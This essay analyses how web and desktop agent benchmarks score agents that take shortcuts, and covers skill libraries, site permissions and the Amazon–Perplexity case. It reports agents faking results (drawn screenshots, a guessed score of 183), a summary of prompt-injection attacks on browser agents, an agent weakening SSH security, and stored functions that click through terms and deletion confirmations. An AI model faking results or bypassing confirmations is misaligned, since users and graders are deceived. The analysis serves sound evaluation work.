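WebArena penalises an agent that never loads a page, but only on some tasks. For those tasks the penalty is often fair, since the user asked for a page and the agent has none to show. An agent can still take a shortcut on these tasks, because the URL check covers only the address where the browser stopped. It could do all its searching through the server, open the correct address as its last action and pass.

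WebArena-Verified is stricter because its checker also uses the recorded interactions. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this when they tested the agent Baya in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. Before Baya touches the live site, a model turns the user's request into a Python program that calls a prepared set of operations for that site. Many of these operations are server calls, and others drive a browser where no suitable server call exists.

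One of WebArena-Verified's checks requires a network request from a browser, so a program that made the right change through the server would have failed it. The URL check also didn't suit an agent that never navigates. Chow and colleagues therefore built a common harness that gives credit whether the change is made through the browser or the server. On 581 tasks, Baya scored 77.8%, a browser-only agent 55.1%, and an agent that could use both the browser and APIs 66.7%.

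Changing the checks was reasonable for testing which design completes more tasks. But Baya's 77.8% isn't a WebArena-Verified score in the usual sense, and it can't fairly be ranked against the scores of agents that had to satisfy the original checks. People also wrote Baya's operations by hand for each site, so its lead over the browser-only agent partly reflects their work.

An agent may also skip pages for security, as Baya does. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page's text, and an agent that reads the page before each action may follow them. Before reading anything from the site, Baya fixes the set of actions it can take. In a security test, 25.5% of attacks succeeded against the browser-only agent and none succeeded against Baya. Baya took 327 seconds and cost $0.70 per task, while the browser-only agent took 60 seconds and cost $0.16. Chow and colleagues suggest saving and reusing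 Baya's programs to reduce that cost, which would make them much like a skill library.

### How much of a desktop test needs the screen

The best evidence on how much skipping the interface can matter comes from desktop tests, where an agent can use the command line to bypass almost any window. OSWorld gives an agent a Linux computer and 361 tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. When the agent has finished, a program checks the state of the machine and does not penalize the agent for taking an unexpected route.

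The research group Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, the text window where users type commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. These percentages are rough because one person classified the tasks and a second checked a random sample.

Some tasks in the first group explicitly call for the terminal, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. Others can be done either way. For example, an agent can install an extension in the code editor VS Code through its menus or with a single command. A typical task in the second group is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short script can edit the file directly.

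Using a terminal is part of using a computer, so these tasks suit a test of computer use in general, and Epoch AI doesn't conclude that they are bad. But the results are hard to interpret, because a model whose score goes up may have become better at writing scripts without getting better at finding buttons.

Taking away an agent's code tools doesn't fully solve this, because an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI found cases where models without code tools downloaded software packages for editing spreadsheets.

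### An agent that never saw the screen

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same point more directly by rerunning OSWorld with two agents based on GPT-5.5. One had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other never saw the screen and could only run commands and code, including code that controls a web browser. Both had the same tasks, machine and instruction wording.

| | Commands and code, no screen | Screen, mouse and keyboard |
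|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| Chrome browser | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| GIMP image editor | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Average steps | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The overall difference of 1.8 points amounts to six or seven tasks, so the two agents did about equally well. The agent without a screen took half as many steps, because one command can change a whole file.

Its 79.1% success rate is much higher than the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI had listed as needing little clicking. Some of the extra successes may come from the tasks that are impossible by design, about 8% of the benchmark, which an agent passes by saying they can't be done. Most probably don't, which suggests that a strong model can complete tasks without the graphical interface even where a careful human reviewer didn't expect it to.

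These figures come from a GPT-5.5 judge instead of OSWorld's own checker. The judge had access to the machine and the correct outcome, and it decided whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted, whatever route the agent took. People reviewed the judge's reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues used this method because the original checker missed real successes when the agent had edited a file or controlled the browser through code, and accepted some GIMP edits that were fake or had changed nothing. A checker can therefore be biased towards the expected route by accident, because its author looked for the traces that route leaves.

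This strongly supports the first argument. The agent without a screen can't have used the visual interface, yet it scored as well as an agent that used only that interface. Readers therefore need to know which actions an agent could take before they can treat its OSWorld score as evidence of skill with windows and buttons.

### Another route or a faked result

*WeaveBench* mainly introduces a benchmark of 114 tasks that each require both the screen and commands. In one type of task, the agent has to play a game to find a bug and then fix the code. Agents with only the screen or only commands solved at most 3.5% of the tasks, while the best agent with both, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, solved 41.2%. The screen-only agents scored low partly because their screenshots overflowed the model's memory before they could finish.

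The judge for this benchmark reads the record of the whole attempt as well as the results. For GPT-5.5, grading only the results gave a success rate of 53.5%, while grading the whole attempt gave 33.3%, a difference of 23 tasks.

In some of the cases behind such differences, the agent made up a result rather than taking a shortcut such as a promoted URL. One task asked for three images captured from DS9, a program for viewing astronomical data. DS9 failed to start, so the agent drew similar images with a plotting library and saved them under the names of the missing screenshots. In another task, the agent had to calculate a score from the letters on the screen of a word game, but it picked 183 from a plausible range instead.

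Both agents also failed by the standard of the second argument, because the user asked for images from the viewer and a calculated score, and neither exists. An endpoint that returns the true price of a kayak does give the user what they asked for. Li, Zhou and colleagues made the same distinction on OSWorld, where their judge accepted other routes that really produced the result and rejected routes that faked it.

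A final-state checker gives the same result whether an agent calculated the answer 183 or invented it, and whether it added an item to a wish list by clicking or by sending a request. A benchmark that accepts any honest route may therefore still need a record of the agent's steps to confirm that it didn't invent the answer.

### What happens when the route is fixed

A proper comparison of interfaces has to restrict each agent to its own interface. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Each task had the same goal, starting state and checker for both kinds of agent. One kind could use only the screen. The other could use only ready-made commands for each application, from a collection called CLI-Anything, and wasn't allowed to edit the files directly.

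Their reason is similar to the first argument. When an agent freely combines screenshots, scripts, file edits and APIs, it is hard to tell whether it used the application's interface or bypassed it.

| Model | Screen only | Ready-made commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | – | 69.3% |

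The best screen agent scored 59.1% and the best command agent scored 48.2%, even though the command agent used a newer model. When both types of agent used the same model, the screen agents did about twice as well.

That looks like the opposite of the *WeaveBench* result, but the agent without a screen on OSWorld could write any code it liked, while these command agents depended on a prewritten collection of commands. The collection was incomplete, and the original commands could meet only 37.6% of the conditions that the checkers tested. In a sample of 80 failures by the GPT-5.5 agent, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented.

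Zhou, Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, which raised the success rate to 69.3%, a gain of about 93 tasks. But the model could read the checkers, and so what the test would look for, while it made the repairs. The researchers rightly call the result an upper limit and not a fair score. It shows how much the missing commands had lowered the success rate, but not that anyone could have written the right ones without seeing the test.

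Even with that help, two categories got slightly worse, and the web tasks didn't improve. The command agent solved 6 of the 17 Chrome tasks both before and after the repairs, while the best screen agent solved 15. This group is small, but its tasks are the closest to what a web agent does.

The route restrictions came from the prompt. An agent with a shell can edit files even when told not to, so this kind of test depends on the agents obeying or on someone reading the records.

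In the same study, the screen agent also received written steps for 176 tasks, including which menus to open. Its success rate barely changed (59.7% without the steps and 60.2% with them), but its average time fell from 397 seconds to 315. The steps saved the agent some exploring but didn't stop it from making mistakes.

### Treating the interface as the thing under test

Researchers can also test the interface itself. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) kept the tasks, agent and checker fixed and changed only the interface, first by comparing old and new releases of the same programs. With one model, success on tasks in the mapping program QGIS rose from 41% with the oldest release to 69% with the newest, although QGIS's developers had made their changes for human users.

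Next, they built a system that explores an installed program and writes commands for it. It keeps a command only if its effect lasts after the file is saved and reopened. Later it looks for sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests. If the commands in a sequence serve a common goal, it combines them into one larger command, such as making a map layout with a legend, scale bar and title. This is close to what a web agent does when it writes a skill from repeated attempts.

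On 368 tasks, the agent scored 68.5% with the programming interface that came with each program, 72.3% with the new small commands and 74.5% with the larger ones added. The tokens used per task fell from about 84,000 to 23,000 and then 21,000. Adding the larger commands gained only about eight tasks, and those commands came from attempts at tasks in the same collection, although scores also rose in a separate test on held-out tasks.

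Wu and colleagues also used CLI-Anything's software to generate a new set of commands for these programs, and the agent scored 17.4% with them. Missing commands caused 98.7% of the failures, which a reader who saw only the score could easily blame on the agent.

Skipping the windows and menus doesn't invalidate this test, because the agent's interface is a declared part of the experiment. Wu and colleagues state which interface the agent had in each row of results, and they draw conclusions about the interfaces.

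### How test rules settle the matter

In practice, the people who run and report tests decide what counts by controlling the list of actions or by publishing it.

OSWorld's maintainers publish a table of verified results that lists whether each agent could act by writing code and whether it received the accessibility tree, as copied in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Models with neither also appear in a separate table. In August 2026, the best overall result was 90.2%, from an agent with coding actions. Claude Fable 5 led the separate table with 86.0% and was second overall. The gap can't measure the value of code, since the two systems differ in other ways. The table also doesn't show how often an agent with coding actions used them.

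Some developers remove actions instead. Online-Mind2Web's ban on search engines also covers navigation tools that would take the agent straight to another website. For its October 2025 test, Google switched off the "search" and "navigate" actions and deleted every mention of them from the model's instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains the change and reports a score of 69.0%, with each task decided by the majority of three human judgements.

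Switching off "navigate" is stricter than the rule because it also stops the agent from opening a known address on the right site. WALT, by contrast, used promoted URLs for about a third of its tools on the same benchmark. Both set-ups are defensible, but the two scores don't measure quite the same ability.

For a phone benchmark in the same document, Google DeepMind removed eight actions and added three, including one that opens an app by name. This is also a shortcut, since the agent doesn't have to look for the app's icon, but it raises no objection because the benchmark's own list of actions includes it.

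OpenAI's early web agent had no navigation calls. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), it moved between pages with the visible search bar and the back and forward buttons. The same document lists the tips that the agent received for each WebArena site, and one of them is to find a user's posts by visiting `reddit.site/user/<user name>`. The prompt therefore contained a parameterised URL written by a person, so the agent had knowledge of a shortcut even though its actions were restricted.

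OpenAI deserves credit for printing the tips, because readers could not otherwise have known about them. A list of permitted actions leaves out the information an agent already has about a site, which is what a skill library supplies.

### Making shortcuts part of the score

A benchmark can avoid much of the dispute by testing shortcuts openly. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 139 tasks for 11 phone apps, each of which an agent can complete by tapping through the screens. It also supplies 88 shortcuts, including 70 deep links, which open a particular page inside an app and are the phone's equivalent of a promoted URL. No shortcut completes a whole task, so the agent has to decide when to use one and when to tap.

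Nine measures cover success, steps, time and cost, as well as how often the agent calls shortcuts and how often those calls work. Together they let a reader see any gain and where it came from. With the shortcuts, one agent's success rate rose from 35.2% to 63.3%, and it needed about 39% fewer steps, relative to task length, on the tasks it completed.

*MAS-Bench* also scores how well agents write shortcuts. An agent first explores the apps and saves its own shortcuts. The researchers then give them to a standard agent and measure how well that agent does. This separates the quality of the library from the skill of the agent that wrote it, which most of the web studies don't do.

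The supplied shortcuts always worked, but those that agents wrote were less reliable. With the most efficient kind, which adapts to the current screen, the standard agent succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 43% without any shortcuts. An ordinary score for the whole system could have hidden that loss if a good model made up for it.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended OSWorld in a similar way in *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard*. They added tools that an agent can call alongside the mouse and keyboard, because they thought earlier tests had mostly overlooked the ability to use tools. *WeaveBench* points out that most tasks in such mixed tests can still be solved through one channel, so a good score doesn't prove that an agent can combine channels.

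OSWorld 2.0, the newest version of the main benchmark, focuses on difficulty. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, each with many weighted checkpoints. The checkpoints measure how much of a task the agent got right, but unless some of them also examine how the agent did it, they can't detect whether it skipped the interface any more than a single check at the end could.

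### Three questions for any shortcut

Most disputes over a particular score come down to three questions:

1. Did the rules of the test allow the route?
2. Did the people who reported the score disclose it?
3. Does their claim match what the agent actually did?

A forbidden route disqualifies the result under that test's rules, even if the user would have been happy with it. If the route isn't disclosed, readers can't interpret the score. The third question matters most in practice, because a result can come from a permitted, disclosed route and still support a much narrower claim than the paper's abstract makes.

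Almost any test that allows clicking should allow ASI's `search_product`, which only replays clicks and typing. The test report should say that the agent had learned functions and who wrote them. The score then supports the claim that the agent can complete searches on a site it has practised on, but it doesn't show that the agent can find the search box on a new page.

An agent still found the box once, when it recorded the original attempt. If the same model wrote and used the function, it learned to use the interface as well. But GPT-4o-mini got its higher score with functions that GPT-4o had written. That score is evidence that GPT-4o-mini can choose and call functions, while GPT-4o was the model that learned to use the pages.

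WebArena allows every agent to open a URL, so WALT broke no rule by jumping to the results page. Google's settings for Online-Mind2Web would have made the same jump impossible. Prabhu and colleagues disclose how many of their tools depend on URLs, which a success rate alone would not show.

The agent still reads the results and picks a kayak, so the score is evidence that it can understand a page, but not that it can operate the category menu or the sorting control, which it never used. A paper that says its agent "navigates websites" should give a separate result for the tasks in which the agent had to navigate.

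Whether calling an internal endpoint invalidates the result depends heavily on the test. On an ordinary WebArena question, an agent could call the endpoint, report the price and pass. It would fail a URL check unless it also opened the page, and it could fail WebArena-Verified's network check even with the correct result. Online-Mind2Web's judge relies on screenshots, and the agent would have none. No benchmark result can show whether the owner of a live site permits the call.

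A successful call is evidence that the agent can obtain the data, but not that it can use a web page. Tham and colleagues mostly stay within that limit, because they claim from their speed test that stored calls return equivalent data faster than a browser. The same numbers would be misleading as evidence that Unbrowse makes agents better at browsing.

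## What users and site owners have permitted

A checkout page takes an order, shows the total, the delivery date and the returns policy, and asks the buyer to confirm. It may also reject a quantity of zero or disable the payment button until the buyer ticks a box. An agent that skips the page can still place the order, but a success rate doesn't measure whether the user agreed to what was on the page or whether the site's owner allowed the agent to skip it.

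### Accepting terms in code

SkillWeaver's `identify_pill` function for Drugs.com clicks "Agree and Continue" on every call because the agent clicked that link while practising. The code handles agreeing to terms the same way as pressing a search button.

The agent reads the function's description before calling it, and the description that Zheng and colleagues print mentions that the function "agrees to the terms". So the agent can know that there are terms, but not what they are. If the terms include a warning about relying on the result, neither the agent nor the user sees it. If Drugs.com changed its terms but kept the link's label, the function would accept the new terms on its next call.

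When a stored function accepts a site's terms, the user loses the chance to read them. That loss may seem small because people also click through terms without reading them, but the same method can store steps that people do tend to notice. For example, GitLab requires users to type "delete" before it removes a project's merged branches, so that they stop to think before an action that is hard to undo, and SkillWeaver's function types the word for them every time.

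A safer function would stop at such a step, show the user the text and continue only with approval. For terms, it could save the version the user accepted and ask again only if the text changes, so one approval would cover most calls on Drugs.com. Asking for approval would be more of a nuisance at a checkout, where the total differs each time, but users also have more reason to check the details there than anywhere else.

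### Checks in the page and checks on the server

A site can check a request in the browser or on the server. Code in the page can limit a menu to four tickets or show an "Are you sure?" box, but it runs only if the browser loads the page. The server can check who is logged in, what that person may do and whether an item is in stock, and it can apply those checks to every request, however the request arrives.

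GitLab uses both a confirmation step and permission checks to control the deletion of merged branches. The web page requires the user to type "delete", but the documented API call does not. The server still refuses API callers who lack permission, and the call doesn't delete protected branches. An agent that switches from the page to the API therefore skips the chance to reconsider but gains no rights that the user's account lacks.

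The four kinds of shortcut differ in how much of this they keep:

| Shortcut | Who reads the pages along the way? | Do checks in those pages run? | Do the server's checks run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model, at every step | Yes | Yes |
| Code that replays clicks | Nobody, until the function ends | Yes | Yes |
| Promoted URL | Nobody, until the final page | No, for the pages it skips | Yes |
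| Call to an internal endpoint | Nobody | No | Yes |

An "Are you sure?" box may not protect anyone when code replays the clicks, because the box opens as usual and the next line of code closes it.

A site's owner doesn't control what a visitor's browser sends, so careful developers repeat every important check on the server, though some developers forget. Other checks run only on the page because they protect users from their own mistakes. A travel site might warn that a ticket is non-refundable, but there is no reason for its server to reject the booking.

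Internal endpoints carry more of this risk than documented APIs. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that developers design internal endpoints to communicate with browsers and external APIs to serve other programs. An agent that calls an internal endpoint directly may therefore lack safeguards against side effects. If it also holds a key with elevated rights, it may bypass the password prompt or second login step that would have stopped it on the page. Users can control which key they give the agent. An agent that looks up prices, for example, doesn't need a key that can change an account.

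### Saving a harmful side effect

An agent can do what the user asked and also do something the user would never have allowed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which the user wanted a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. While editing the settings for SSH, the system that handles those logins, the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine instead of changing the settings for the new account alone. Passwords are less secure than the other login methods SSH offers, so this change made every account easier to attack.

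The task was a harmless one from OSWorld, slightly reworded but not tampered with. Jones and colleagues excluded slips, such as pressing "Delete" instead of "Save", and looked for cases where the agent's written reasoning showed that it meant to take the harmful action. In this case, the agent had wrongly concluded that the task required the global change.

Such cases came from a system that starts with a slightly altered version of an ordinary request and a harm that seems plausible, then watches what the agent does and keeps rewording the request to bring that harm about. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the system found a harmful result for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that span several applications. These percentages show how often a determined search succeeds. Ordinary users would see such harms much less often, and newer models may behave differently.

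Jones and colleagues studied single attempts and not skill libraries, so the next step is my inference. Suppose that an agent with a skill library had made the same mistake. The restricted account exists and works, so a judge that looks only at the goal would probably accept the attempt. The agent's reasoning might even reassure the judge, since it presents the global change as necessary. A model would then turn the attempt into a function, perhaps like this one:

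```
def create_restricted_user(name):
    add_user(name)
    limit_access(name)
    allow_password_login()    # changes every account
```

The function repeats the bad decision every time the agent calls it. If an administrator turned password logins off, the next call would turn them on again. The agent wouldn't reconsider the decision, because it would see only a function for creating restricted users.

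Running the function again on the same machine wouldn't reveal the fault, because password logins are already on. A better test would start from a clean copy of the machine, run the function and list every setting that changed. This is possible on a computer or a self-hosted site. On someone else's live site, an agent can compare only the pages it can open, such as the account settings and the order history.

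### Code that a person can check

A text search for words such as "agree", "delete", "confirm" and "order" would also find the harmful click in the Drugs.com example in seconds, and this ease of review is the best argument for storing skills as code. An agent that works one click at a time decides afresh on every run, and a reviewer can only read the log afterwards. A reviewer can read a function before anyone uses it, and one review covers every later call to the same version.

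Programmers can also use their existing tools to run code against test accounts, record who changed which line, and restore an earlier version when a change causes trouble. Zheng and colleagues note that Agent Workflow Memory's routines are hard to verify formally because they are written in ordinary language.

How much of this benefit a user gets depends on the code. Anyone can understand `get_by_role("link", name="Agree and Continue")`, but not `click('147')` or a URL in which `sCategory=8` stands for boats. Some functions hand a step to a language model, and no reviewer can know in advance what the model will do. A reviewer may also miss a purchase if it happens inside another function that the reviewed one calls, as in SCAFFOLD's `restock_pantry`.

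If a model automatically rewrites a function after a failure, the earlier approval no longer applies to the new code.

In SkillWeaver, ASI and WALT, models and programs decide which functions enter the library, and no person has to approve them first. Readable code helps only if somebody reads it, and nobody will read 400 functions closely. But a person could check the few that accept terms, spend money, delete something or contact somebody, and require a new check whenever one of them changes.

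### Passing skills to other users

Functions are also easy to share. Zheng and colleagues note that a recorded attempt in Mind2Web averages only 7.3 actions but takes up about 0.3 gigabytes, because it includes screenshots and the pages' code. A function that does the same job is a short piece of text, so thousands of agents can use what one agent wrote after exploring a site.

The permission behind a function doesn't extend to other people who install it. If one user read and accepted the terms on Drugs.com, that user decided only for their own visits. Everyone who later installs `identify_pill` also accepts the terms, probably without knowing they exist. A mistake like the SSH one would also spread to every machine whose agent installed the faulty function.

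Server checks limit some of this. An endpoint that an administrator's agent discovered should reject requests from ordinary accounts. But the server can't detect when a caller with permission doesn't understand the function they're using.

Sharing also affects the site's owner, because an index such as Unbrowse's can send many users to the same internal endpoint at once. The owner might not mind, or even notice, one person's agent calling it. Lù and colleagues note that developers control their web APIs closely and that a server may refuse requests from a client that calls too often. One user's agent could then lose access because of traffic that the index encouraged among all its users.

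A shared skill could come with a plain list of the sites it contacts, the terms it accepts and the things it can change. The user's software could enforce the list, for example by blocking any request to a site that isn't on it. Blocking these requests would also help against a publisher who later redirects a skill to a malicious server, a risk Tham and colleagues acknowledge in Unbrowse. The list wouldn't help if it left out a harmful change the skill could make on an approved site.

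### Interfaces that owners build for agents

Much of this trouble arises because agents use interfaces that weren't designed for them. Lù and colleagues argue that researchers should stop adapting agents to websites and instead help design websites for agents, with what they call an agentic web interface.

They first argue that the current ways for agents to use websites have weaknesses. A screenshot leaves out anything inside a closed menu. The page's full code includes it but can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading that much at every step of a 20-step task could cost about $40. This is an extreme case. The browser agents that Bechard and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged less than $4 per task. Web APIs cost less to read but cover fewer actions than the pages do.

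The argument about owners has held up better. Agents load pages repeatedly, which costs owners money and can slow the site down for people. Owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from machines. As agents get better at solving them, the puzzles get harder and shut out some people too. Rules that exclude all automated visitors also exclude agents that help disabled users.

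Lù and colleagues propose that an agentic interface should be standardised, safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to maintain, and that it should keep people in control and give agents only the information they need. They suggest queuing agent traffic so that the site stays fast for people. A site owner could also let agents do more than the site's API allows but less than a person can do on its pages.

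The proposal deliberately includes no prototype, and it assumes that site owners want agents to visit and only need a better way to receive them. That may be true of a library catalogue or a government office, but a shop that earns money from recommendations and adverts may prefer that people keep looking at its pages.

#### WebMCP

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, is the closest thing to such an interface in a browser. It lets a page offer its own tools to a visiting agent (Chrome, 2026). A shop could register `filter_results` or `checkout` and define each tool's inputs and output. Developers can write the tools in JavaScript or annotate an existing HTML form.

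A WebMCP tool is much like a function that WALT or SkillWeaver would write, except that the site's owner wrote it. The agent doesn't have to guess what a button does or work out that boats are category 8, and the owner has clearly permitted the call.

WebMCP tools also run visibly on the page, so the terms and prices can stay in front of the user. For a purchase, a developer can have the tool open a confirmation dialog. This preserves much of what an endpoint call skips, if the developer adds the dialog and a person is there to answer it. According to Chrome's guide, WebMCP is designed mainly for a browser with a person present, though it may work without one.

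It meets only some of the principles. An agent has to open a site to find out whether it offers tools, so the owner still pays to serve the page. Developers of complex sites will probably have to restructure some of their code.

WebMCP is also far from being a standard. Chrome is running an origin trial, which lets sites try an unfinished feature with real visitors. *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's announcement, lists versions 149 to 156 for the trial and estimates that the feature will ship in version 157. In W3C TAG's design review, *Incubation*, a participant summed up Mozilla's position as interested and watching, and that of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, as negative. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* rates WebMCP as very unlikely to gain support from all the main browsers in its current form.

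The specification, *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google. It began as a draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group, outside the formal standards track of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Members discussed moving it to a working group, where standards are made, according to minutes published in June (W3C, 2026). Mozilla's representative had no strong opinion but thought the move made sense. Until other browsers support WebMCP, an agent will find these tools on few sites and will still need its own skills for the rest.

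### When the owner says no

Amazon has told two AI companies that their agents may not shop in its store. The first dispute, with Perplexity, has produced the most important US ruling so far on web agents that enter a site against its owner's wishes.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in the Amazon store, but Comet's agent shopped there anyway. On October 31, 2025, Moez Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, wrote to Perplexity and accused it of covert intrusion and of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it.

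Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorisation. Customers had agreed to the agent's access, but the court treated Amazon's withdrawal of permission as decisive.

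On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the order. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) was based on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers and did not address whether the access was authorised.

Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser exchanges requests with Amazon. The federal law applies to "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. Smith treated the Assistant as a tool, so on the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers.

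Neither side had a precedent that matched the case exactly. In 2016 the same court had held Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges had simply assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In a 2022 case, a lower court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers when it passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. Unlike that extension, the Assistant actively moves around the site.

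Two other points favoured Perplexity. The federal act is mainly a criminal law, so courts must read any real ambiguity in it against liability. And if Perplexity had broken the act, its customers might have been guilty of helping, but Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using a browser.

The ruling concerns a temporary order, not the final outcome, and binds only courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Smith left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

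On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's renewed attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. It also reports Amazon's second dispute, which began the day before that filing.

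That dispute is with Meta, whose assistant Muse also shops for its users. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

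Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. The appeals court had found a similar argument weak, that Perplexity's agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this harm more abstract than those in earlier cases, and thought it unclear how far customers would hold the agent responsible when they had chosen to use it.

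### What the ruling means for stored shortcuts

No court has yet ruled on a skill library, so applying this case to one involves some guesswork. A function that replays clicks in the user's own browser is the closest match to Comet. An endpoint call from the user's computer also reaches the site without passing through the developer's servers, but it bypasses the site's pages, a difference the court had no reason to consider. If a company runs its agents on its own servers and contacts the site from there, the main fact in Perplexity's favour is missing.

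The distinction in contract law is instead between authorised and unauthorised agents. In its message, Amazon objects to any unauthorised agent, whether it clicks through every page or calls an endpoint. An owner who forbids agents has forbidden all four kinds of shortcut, as well as agents that read every page.

If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. McCarthy (2026), in the guest blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the ruling a clear improvement on the lower court's. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could therefore face serious legal risk unless they check their permission to visit every site they use. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support an owner who has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon has. Owners need some power to keep out hostile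 traffic, and he expects them to claim more than they need.

It is also uncertain whether a user is bound when a tool clicks "Agree and Continue". A site could argue that a user who sends a tool to its pages accepts whatever the tool accepts. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on access, so it didn't decide this. If another court agreed with the site, a user could be bound by terms that no person or model had read, because of a line of code that an agent wrote while practising.
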